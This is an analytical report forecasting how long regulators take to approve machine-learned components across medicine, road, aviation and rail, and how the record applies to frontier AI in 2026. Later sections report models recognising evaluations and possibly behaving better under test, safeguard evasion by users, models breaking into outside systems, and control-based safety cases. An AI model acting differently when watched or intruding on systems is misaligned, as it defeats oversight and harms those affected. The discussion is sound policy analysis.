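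Very high reliability is hard to show by testing in ordinary software too. The IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing but acknowledges this difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Aviation regulators never solved the problem for conventional code. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners excludes software faults. For software, regulators instead accept written requirements, traceable code and structural coverage as evidence of careful development. Developers can't supply that evidence in the usual form for a neural network. Until regulators trust learning assurance as much, they have to rely more on measured performance, but measurement can't show reliability close to what level A requires.

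### Why medicine moved first and aviation started at levels C and D

Medical regulators could accept fairly high error rates, such as IDx-DR's one missed case in eight, because existing screening also missed many cases. A trial with a few hundred affected patients can measure errors that common. If the FDA had required a miss rate below one in a million, IDx would have needed to test about three million affected patients without a miss.

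Diagnostic devices also make far fewer decisions than control systems. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test programs against their target if each test took a tenth of a second. A program that receives ten inputs a second, like a flight control computer, would need 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years, because it has far fewer chances to fail during the ten hours that the target covers. A device that screens one patient at a time is closer to the second program, and its developer can run thousands of archived images overnight. Butler and Finelli warn that someone must also establish the right answer to each test, which often takes longer than running it. In medicine, a biopsy or a panel of experts has often already supplied that answer.

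In aviation, developers can feasibly gather the evidence needed for level C, particularly if they count encounters instead of hours. Suppose a pilot needs the traffic detector once every 1,000 hours of flight. If the detector misses one aircraft in 100, it fails once in 100,000 hours, which is the level C rate. Showing this takes about 300 encounters without a miss, which a company can stage or collect from recordings. The safe.trAIn team set its target per obstacle for a similar reason. At level A, the same method would require three million encounters representative of real flights.

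Regulators have not given this arithmetic as their reason for starting at the lower levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA excluded levels A and B because experience with machine learning is limited and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. But the cutoff is roughly where testing alone stops being practical, and better techniques would matter less if tests could show that a system was safe enough.

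Self-driving cars carry passengers because American states let companies begin without first showing that fatal errors are extremely rare, as they would have to be to match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could show this before putting the cars on sale. These cars are consistent with the explanation above, because the difficulty of producing the evidence delays approval only where regulators require that evidence first.

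### Ways around the limit

Engineers have four main ways to address the arithmetic. None removes the limit for a network that interprets images, but each can reduce how much engineers have to prove by testing.

The oldest objection concerns redundancy. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, once a second, and each of which fails once in a million executions. Two programs will fail together about once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent, but the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they are not. Testing cannot show which figure is closer, because the joint failures would be as rare as the failures the assessor wants to rule out.

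Separately written programs may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. The same probably applies to neural networks, since two detectors trained on similar pictures are both likely to struggle in haze. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more. For example, glare does not affect radar, although a small glider may be hard to detect with either radar or a camera.

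In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) estimate that redundant cameras could keep dangerous failures on driverless freight trains below one in 10 million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h. Their design has three camera units with two channels each, and the train reverts to a safe state unless all three units agree. They conclude that regulators could already certify such a system, but their estimate assumes that the channels fail independently. When TÜV Rheinland assessed safe.trAIn, it could not establish that combining detectors had improved the result, which shows how hard independence is to demonstrate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks more generally that costly analyses in support of very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong".

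A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the learned component during operation. It can check whether the aircraft is still inside its operating domain, whether the camera image resembles the training data, and whether the output is physically plausible. If the aircraft appears to jump two kilometres between frames, for example, the output is probably wrong. When a check fails, the monitor can discard the output, warn the pilot or switch to a conventional backup. Engineers can write much of a monitor as conventional code and certify it by the usual methods. Cima and colleagues consider input checks essential, because performance figures from the test set apply only to images similar to those in the set.

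If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, it reduces the rate of dangerous failures a hundredfold, so a component with a demonstrated level C rate could meet the level B figure. But the developer has to demonstrate that catch rate, and the most important errors occur on familiar-looking images, where such a monitor is least likely to notice them. The system also needs a safe way to respond when the monitor detects an error. A train can stop, which makes monitors more useful on railways than in an aircraft that depends on the learned component to land.

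Formal verification replaces testing with mathematical proof. Its best-known success with neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its lookup tables. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a program that checks a property over a whole range of inputs. One property was that, within a stated range of positions and speeds, the networks never advise a weak turn when a strong one is necessary. Reluplex proved some properties, found inputs that violated others, and timed out on a few.

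A proof of this kind covers infinitely many situations, so it avoids the arithmetic. EASA studied the approach with Collins Aerospace in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, and the MLEAP team used ACAS Xu as one of its test cases. Camera networks are much harder to verify, because each tile in the aircraft detector has 786,432 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, which faster computers won't provide. Engineers can define a strong turn with numbers, but nobody can define every arrangement of pixels that shows a helicopter. The missing specification therefore limits formal verification as well. Littlewood and Strigini add that any proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

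Systems in service can eventually accumulate the operating hours that tests cannot. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches, which ran complex software, reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Nobody could have proved in advance that they would meet it. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars is unrealistically small. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400, and the 275 million miles would take just over five months.

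Regulators have to allow the product into use before they can collect this evidence, so they need a role in which its failures do little harm, such as an advisory one can be. If 1,000 light aircraft carried the traffic detector and each flew 300 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 300,000 hours a year. One year without a failure would support a level C failure rate. Supporting a level B rate would take a century without a failure, and level A would take 10,000 years, even if the developer never changed the model.

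## Turn the dates into durations and a distribution

A forecaster needs to know how many years each step took. The table measures those years from milestone 1, the regulator's first document devoted to learned components. A ">" marks a censored case, where the step had not happened by 6 December 2026. A minus sign means the step came before milestone 1.

| Milestone | Medical devices (US) | Road vehicles (type approval) | Aircraft (Europe) | Rail (Europe) |
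|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First document (start) | April 2019 | June 2018 | February 2020 | October 2023 |
| 2. First approval, person checking | −23.5 | 7.8 if Tesla's Dutch approval counts | >6.8 | >3.1 |
| 3. First approval, nobody checking | −20.9 | >8.4 | >6.8 | >3.1 |
| 4. First industry standard | about 4.2 | 6.5 | >6.8 | >3.1 |
| 5. First final rule or guidance | 5.7 | >8.4 | >6.8 | >3.1 |
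| 6. Routine approval | −5 to −2 | >8.4 | >6.8 | >3.1 |

In the road column, an approval counts only if the regulator examined the machine-learned part. Measuring American aviation from the FAA's 2024 roadmap would give more than 2.3 years in every row.

At most seven of the 20 intervals have ended, and five of those seven are medical. Rail's unfinished intervals are the shortest only because they started last.

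### How medicine took both 0 years and 23 years

The FDA began approving diagnostic devices with learned components in September 1995 and published its first paper on machine learning in April 2019. A company with a good device in April 2019 did not have to wait for the agency to become willing to approve it, so by that measure medicine took 0 years. But the FDA had approved learned components for 23 and a half years before it wrote anything about them, and for 29 years before it issued its first final guidance.

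The first figure is useful for forecasting when products will reach the market, and the second shows that an assurance regime can arrive decades later.

The ranking of the other industries also changes with the starting point. The next table keeps the end point at milestone 2, the first approval with a person checking, and varies the start. For aviation, it uses an earlier application date than PilotEye's, because Avionics International (2020) reported that EASA had confirmed it received its first formal applications for AI-based aircraft systems in 2019.

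| Start | Medical devices | Road vehicles | Aircraft | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known application | 1.0 | at least 1.5 | >6.9 | no application known |
| Regulator's first document | −23.5 | 7.8 | >6.8 | >3.1 |
| Demonstration | unknown | about 22 | >3.9 | >8 |

The road figures depend on counting Tesla's Dutch approval as acceptance. The demonstrations are Mobileye's 2004 work on pedestrian detection, the flight tests in the FAA's 2022 report with Daedalean, and Siemens's 2018 tram, if learned software did part of its detection.

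Approval of road vehicles looks quick when measured from the application and very slow when measured from the demonstration, mostly because carmakers spent years working on their products before submitting them. It is too early to tell whether aviation is faster or slower than road transport when both are measured from the first document. Aviation will be slower if it has no approval by about the end of 2027.

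### What to do with unfinished cases

Averaging only the finished cases understates the typical wait because it leaves out the slow cases. For milestone 4, the first industry standard, the finished cases are medicine at 4.2 years and road transport at 6.5, which average about 5.4. Treating the unfinished cases as if they ended today also understates the wait, because those cases are still running.

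The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of industries still waiting after a given time, using each unfinished case for as long as its record lasts. Whenever an event happens, the method multiplies this estimate by the share of industries still under observation that did not have the event. An industry whose record ends without an event drops out of later counts but does not lower the estimate.

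| Years since first document | What happens | Industries under observation just before | Estimated share still without a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Rail's record ends | 4 | 100% |
| 4.2 | Medicine gets a standard | 3 | 100% × 2/3 = 67% |
| 6.5 | Road transport gets a standard | 2 | 67% × 1/2 = 33% |
| 6.8 | Aviation's record ends | 1 | 33% |

The median wait, the point where the curve first falls to half or below, is therefore 6.5 years. A third of industries would still be waiting after that, but counting only the finished cases would put that share at zero. The medical standard dates from some time in 2023, and the percentages are the same whichever month is used.

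With only four cases, the estimate is imprecise. A common method of calculating a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 1% to 77% for the share still waiting after 6.5 years. One more event could also change the curve sharply. If EUROCAE and SAE International publish their joint aviation standard on 31 December 2026, the wait will end at 6.9 years for the last industry under observation, and the estimated share still waiting will fall from 33% to zero at that point.

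The method gives even less information about milestone 5, the first final rule or guidance. The curve drops to 67% at 5.7 years, when the FDA issued its guidance, and stays there until the road record ends at 8.4 years. It never reaches 50%, so there is no median to report. The 5.7 years comes from the only industry that reached this milestone, so it can't be treated as the typical wait.

### A constant-rate estimate

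A forecaster who needs a number beyond the end of the curve has to assume something about the years nobody has observed. The simplest assumption is a constant rate, as in the arithmetic of rare failures. Since nobody knows the rate, the calculation averages over all possible rates and gives more weight to those that fit the record. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a conventional assumption for an unknown rate that in effect adds half an event to the count. With *k* events in *T* industry-years of waiting, the chance of an event within *t* further years is

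1 − (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^(*k* + 0.5).

For the first final rule or guidance, *k* is 1 and the waiting time *T* is 24.0 years, the sum of 5.7 for medicine, 8.4 for road vehicles, 6.8 for aviation and 3.1 for rail. The chance that an industry still waiting today gets no final guidance in the next ten years is (24 / 34)^1.5, or 0.593, so it has about a 41% chance of getting it by the end of 2036.

| Event | *k* | *T* | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
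|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industry standard | 2 | 20.6 | 11% | 42% | 63% |
| First final rule or guidance | 1 | 24.0 | 6% | 25% | 41% |
| First unchecked approval, if the regulator must have examined the learned part | 0 | 18.3 | 3% | 11% | 20% |
| First unchecked approval, if approving the whole vehicle is enough | 1 | 12.3 | 11% | 40% | 59% |

The last two rows exclude medicine because its first unchecked approval came before the measurement period began. Excluding it makes those estimates too pessimistic for an industry chosen at random, but not necessarily for the three industries still waiting for such an approval.

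The last two rows differ only in whether Honda's 2020 approval counts, and counting it triples the ten-year estimate. The prior also has a large effect when no event has happened. Adding one imaginary event instead of half an event would raise the 20% estimate to 35%.

Even the moderate-looking figures are very uncertain. One event in 24 industry-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from once in 5 years to less than once in 200 years. The ten-year chance of final guidance could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 86%, and 41% is an average over that range. The record for standards is slightly more informative, with a ten-year range of 18% to 96%.

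Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* addresses a flaw in Laplace's rule of succession, which gives different answers depending on the unit of time. After one year without an event, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an event in the next year if the forecaster counts in years, and about 50% if the forecaster counts in days. The constant-rate formula gives the same answer in any unit. Epoch AI adds that methods using specific knowledge of a case do better in practice than those that start from ignorance.

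We know enough about these committees to adjust the 11% estimate of the chance of a standard within a year. No committee publishes a standard in its first month, so the chance of publication probably starts near zero and rises once a draft exists. Aviation has a draft that has already been through a ballot, so its chance is surely better than 11%. Rail's main standard advises against machine learning and its committee has no method to offer, so 11% is probably too high for rail.

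### How far announced dates slip

Official target dates are another kind of specific knowledge, but only if a forecaster knows how reliable they have been. One measure is the slippage ratio:

time from the announcement to the actual event / time from the announcement to the target date.

A ratio of 1 means the work finished on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as promised. If the event has not happened, the numerator runs to 6 December 2026, so the ratio is a minimum. The table uses 31 December for targets that name only a year, which favours the people who set them.

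| Item | Announced | First target | Outcome | Years late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee's statement of concerns | August 2019 | February 2020 | April 2021 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Joint standard, ED-324 | February 2021 | 2022 | still a draft | >3.9 | >3.0 |
| Avidyne and Daedalean's traffic detector | April 2021 | 2022 | no known certificate | >3.9 | >3.2 |
| EASA guidance, Level 1 AI | February 2020 | 2021 | December 2021 | 0 | 1.0 |
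| EASA guidance, Level 2 AI | February 2020 | 2022 | March 2024 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| EASA guidance, Level 3 AI | February 2020 | 2024 | proposed June 2026, not final | >1.9 | >1.3 |
| First European approvals of AI in aircraft | February 2020 | 2025 | none known | >0.9 | >1.1 |

The earliest target for ED-324 comes from *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a conference talk by three of the European group's leaders. It scheduled the first issue for 2022 and a second, on other AI technologies, for 2024. By June 2024, the first public version was expected in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024). The target has since slipped to the end of 2026. For nearly six years, the scheduled publication date has been no more than two years away.

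The traffic detector became PilotEye. AIN's *Avidyne Plans To Certify First AI Avionics in 2022* (2021) reported the original certification target eight months before Avidyne applied for approval, so that date can't have reflected any regulator's estimate of the work.

EASA's targets, from its first roadmap, EASA (2020), proved much more accurate. One reason is that EASA can publish a concept paper on its own authority, while ED-324 needs agreement in a committee that had more than 500 members in 2021, and a certificate needs a finished product. EASA also set most of its targets several years ahead, and a longer planned duration makes the ratio smaller for the same delay.

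EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says the original timetable, including the date for first approvals, relied on the major companies' predictions and was expected to need adjustment. It calls the timetable "aggressive" and credits it with getting early guidance written. Some of the slippage was therefore foreseeable, and perhaps useful to EASA.

The more distant forecasts moved further. Between the 2020 and 2023 roadmaps, published a little over three years apart, the expected date for single-pilot airliners moved from 2030 to about 2035, and the date for fully autonomous airliners moved from 2035 to after 2050. Both dates slipped by more than the time between the roadmaps, so the expected wait was longer in 2023 than in 2020.

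Both EASA roadmaps schedule finalised guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 AI for 2026, so that target also falls due this month. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA would also issue its second rule proposal in 2026, but in September AVweb still described that proposal as a future step. EASA's target for completing its whole AI policy is still 2028, as it was in 2020.

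All seven entries come from aviation, so the ratios may not apply elsewhere. Other industries have published fewer dates, and some of those, such as CENELEC's April 2027 target for amending its rail software standard, have not yet passed.

### How much of the delay is ordinary

Slow rules and missed targets are common in regulation that has nothing to do with machine learning. The closest comparison in aviation is the guidance on multi-core processors. In February 2020, EASA still expected joint guidance that year. Measured from then, the ratios of actual to expected time were 2.2 for EASA and 4.5 for the FAA. ED-324's ratio of just over 3 lies between them.

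For American rules in general, the figures depend heavily on which rules a study includes:

- GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found an average of about 4 years across 16 case-study rules, with a range from about 1 year to nearly 14.
- GAO also examined the workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than 7 years on average.
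- Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from a consumer advocacy group, found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average if the agency first published an advance notice asking for comments. That was twice as long as rules without the notice.
- Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, from a libertarian think tank, puts the median at only 13 months and argues that long delays are specific to certain agencies. OSHA's rules averaged a decade from proposal to completion, but there were only four of them.

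The last two organisations disagree partly because one reports an average and the other a median. A few very slow rules raise an average but hardly affect a median. The Cato Institute's median also includes some rules it calls "instantaneous". All these studies count only rules that agencies finished, which creates the same bias as dropping the censored cases, so the ordinary delay is probably longer than they report.

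Public Citizen's figure of 4.4 years is the best comparison for the FDA, because the FDA's 2019 discussion paper served much the same purpose as an advance notice. The FDA took 5.7 years to reach final guidance, which is 1.3 years longer, so less than a quarter of the delay is unusual by this comparison. The true excess could be larger, because guidance requires fewer procedures than a binding rule.

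It helps to split each wait at the first formal draft.

| Document | First public paper to draft | Draft to final version |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change control plans | 4.0 years | 1.7 years |
| EASA specifications for AI | 5.7 years | >1.0 year |
| EASA guidance on multi-core processors | about 6 years | 1.3 years |

Once the FDA had a draft, it took an ordinary length of time to finish it. Most of the wait came earlier, while the agencies and the industry worked out what to require. If learned components cause extra delay, it should appear at this earlier stage. Yet EASA took about as long to draft requirements for multi-core processors, which had written specifications and traceable code, as it did for AI.

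Standards show a similar pattern. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* warned in 2022 that the joint standard might take many years, because earlier aviation standards had. The committee behind DO-178C worked from 2005 to 2011. The machine-learning committee has worked for about seven and a half years so far, which is only slightly longer, although it had no earlier edition to revise.

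The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming most of the paperwork delay on machine learning, but the case is stronger for approvals. Transport Canada authorised a level A multi-core flight computer about seven years after the first public paper on the subject. The wait for approval of a learned component at any level has now lasted almost as long, and nobody expects level A approval soon.

Political pressure can shorten these waits. The law firm Littler reports in *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* that 9 of the 58 OSHA standards GAO studied had statutory deadlines, and OSHA finished those in half the time on average. Congress may have set deadlines mainly for urgent or simple rules, so a deadline would not necessarily halve the time for a hard one. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has also sped up EASA's work.

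### Limits of four connected cases

The four industries copy one another, but the calculations treat them as independent. Rail and automotive standards both borrow from IEC 61508, and the FAA and EASA are waiting for the same industry standard. According to its second roadmap, EASA also follows the international and European committees on general AI standards and tries to keep its guidance consistent with theirs. If two industries are waiting for the same research result, the 24 industry-years count part of that wait twice, and the real uncertainty is wider than the calculated range. Several industries could also finish close together once one of them finds an acceptable method.

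Most of the milestones are firsts, and their timing depends on the number of applicants. Suppose approvals arrive independently at a constant rate, so that each applicant waits ten years on average. The first approval then takes an average of ten years with one applicant but only one year with ten, even though the regulator treats them all the same. Medicine had many companies making diagnostic devices, while rail may have had no applicants. An early first approval therefore partly reflects the number of applicants, and is weak evidence of how long the next one will wait. Milestone 6, routine approval, is less sensitive to one unusually fast approval, but only medicine is known to have reached it.

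The public rarely learns about failed applications. EASA would not identify the projects it received in 2019, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether those applicants are still waiting, have withdrawn or have removed the learned part. Some may have removed it, since EASA says in its second roadmap that aviation's safety requirements were pushing some applicants towards AI built on explicit rules. If a company makes this change and gets its product approved, the record will not show that it tried to certify a learned component.

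The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that cases leave the record for reasons unrelated to how long they would have waited, but companies are most likely to give up on a learned component when approval looks furthest away. A curve of waits from application to approval would therefore fall too quickly, even if regulators published the date of every application.

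## Judge how far the record applies to advanced AI

Every product in the record does one task, such as reading smears or spotting aircraft. Advanced AI in 2026 mostly means general-purpose models, which write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Policymakers call the most capable ones frontier models. People already use general-purpose models with and without a human check, but no safety regulator in Europe or the United States has approved one for general use.

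### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the fullest set of rules. Its Artificial Intelligence Act was published in July 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. All these developers must document their models. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, they must normally also test the model for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026.

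Independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice for the Commission in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter decides what level of risk is unacceptable, tests each new frontier model against that level, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can ask questions or step in later, but the company does not need the office's approval to release the model.

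Signing the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated October 2026). The Commission has not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, so it took about 1.8 times as long as the April deadline allowed. The others are still unfinished.

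The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June (*Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the postponement only gave Brussels more time.

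California and New York rely on disclosure and do not require companies to get permission in advance. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.

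The US government has no general power to approve models either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no authority to block a launch. The White House finished a testing framework in August but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

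In June the Commerce Department used national-security powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after users reportedly got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The government issued the order before it had published any method for judging frontier models.

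Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the developers. They produce evidence but do not approve the models.

China is a partial exception. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, and regulators had registered hundreds of services by the end of 2024. A 2024 technical document sets pass marks, such as refusing at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. But the assessment mostly tests what a model will write, especially about politics, and tests very little whether it could cause a disaster. China's experience shows that approval can become routine within months if the regulator picks something easy to count.

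### Developers' own rules, and who checks them

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to safeguards if its models reach those capabilities. Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its models have reached them.

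Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue from evidence that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports are close to safety cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed them, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The evidence a developer submits has not always supported its conclusion. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). Part of the argument relied on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. In the older industries, an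 assessor who had to look elsewhere for the evidence would normally return the submission to the applicant.

Reviewers' access has improved quickly. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's.

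That team had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 working hours, about a third of the time the Dutch vehicle authority spent testing Tesla's driver-assistance system.

METR published the team's findings on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they have to trust the Dutch authority's on Tesla, although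 the Dutch authority, unlike METR, could have refused approval.

On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic made this decision itself, and it has not been established that the review prompted it.

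| Milestone | General-purpose AI in the EU and US, as of 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. First document on these models | July 2024, EU |
| 2. First approval with a person checking | None after 2.4 years |
| 3. First approval with nobody checking | None after 2.4 years |
| 4. First industry standard | None after 2.4 years; the EU has not requested one |
| 5. First final rule or guidance | July 2025, EU code of practice |
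| 6. Routine approval | None after 2.4 years |

The EU took one year to go from its first document to final guidance, while the FDA took 5.7 years. The drafters of the EU's code of practice missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by only ten weeks. They could work fast partly because they let the companies make the hardest decision, which is how much risk is acceptable. The lack of approvals also means something different for frontier AI than for aviation. Avidyne has been waiting for an aviation approval since 2021, while no frontier developer is waiting because frontier AI has no approval process.

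### Why assurance could take longer than the record suggests

The aircraft detector only has to work within its operating domain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that safety engineering depends on having such a domain, and that nobody can properly assess the risks of a general-purpose model without one.

One reply is to limit the claim by type of harm instead of by use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how this could work for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, designs test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them. If the model cannot do the tasks, it does not matter who is using it or why. But the argument no longer holds once a model can do them. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could expose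 weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The developer of such a model must instead show that its safeguards will withstand everyone who tries to get around them, which is again an open-ended claim. The need for such a claim seems to me the most serious mismatch with the record.

Nobody has agreed on an acceptable failure rate for advanced AI either. American nuclear regulators use a guideline of no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that AI has no such publicly agreed threshold and that companies have set their own instead. The record suggests that regulation can start without a numerical threshold. The 2026 UN driving rules do so, but they can use a careful human driver as a benchmark. A system that millions of people use at once has no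 obvious human equivalent. Even if regulators set a strict threshold, testing alone could not confirm that a system met it, because measuring such rare failures would take too many tests.

Frontier models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to separate test material from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Newer models are much more capable. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6.

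Car regulators have dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and Europe began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. AI developers can likewise examine samples of real use. This should reveal common misbehaviour, but it is less helpful for a rare, catastrophic act, which may not appear in any sample before the harm is done.

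The pace of releases is another problem. METR's review of the models from mid-July came out 16 weeks later. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI advanced about as much in those 16 weeks as it used to in seven months, and a European standard takes years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that improve themselves without human researchers less than a year away. That is one reading of an uncertain estimate, since METR would not be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The FDA's change control plans would solve only part of the problem, because a company has to describe its changes in advance, and a frontier developer often finds out what a new model can do only after training it.

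Finally, AI regulators are new. The United States has regulated aviation since 1926, while the EU's AI Office dates from 2024. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that the underlying science is also missing, with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone discusses auditing safety cases.

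However, experience did not make the older regulators quick. After almost a century of practice, the FAA is still not known to have approved a learned component. A new agency might well approve models sooner because it has no tradition of stricter requirements. Forecasters would then have reason to expect an earlier first approval, but not a much earlier working assurance regime.

### Why it could come sooner

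Politicians are giving frontier AI far more attention than they ever gave software used at cruising altitude. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among three senators, including the Republican majority leader and a senior Democrat, on a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block a release. Companies could appeal to a federal court. In the record, workplace safety rules with deadlines set by Congress took half as long as those without.

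But this attention has not yet produced agreement. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests. A 269-page House draft from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Europe, political pressure has recently led to postponements.

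An accident could break the deadlock. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and by the following June Congress had required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created the FAA about two years later.

AI has already had a milder test of this idea. After a run of incidents in which models broke into outside computer systems, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and board oversight but relies on the industry to police itself. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. A deadlier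 incident would probably produce a statute, which might be a ban, but it would not produce a test method.

Regulators can also copy what other industries worked out, above all the safety case. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a frontier developer could make:

- The model is incapable of causing a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it even if it tried.
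- It is capable and not fully contained, but it can be trusted to behave well.
- More advanced AI advisers, themselves shown to be credible, judge it safe.

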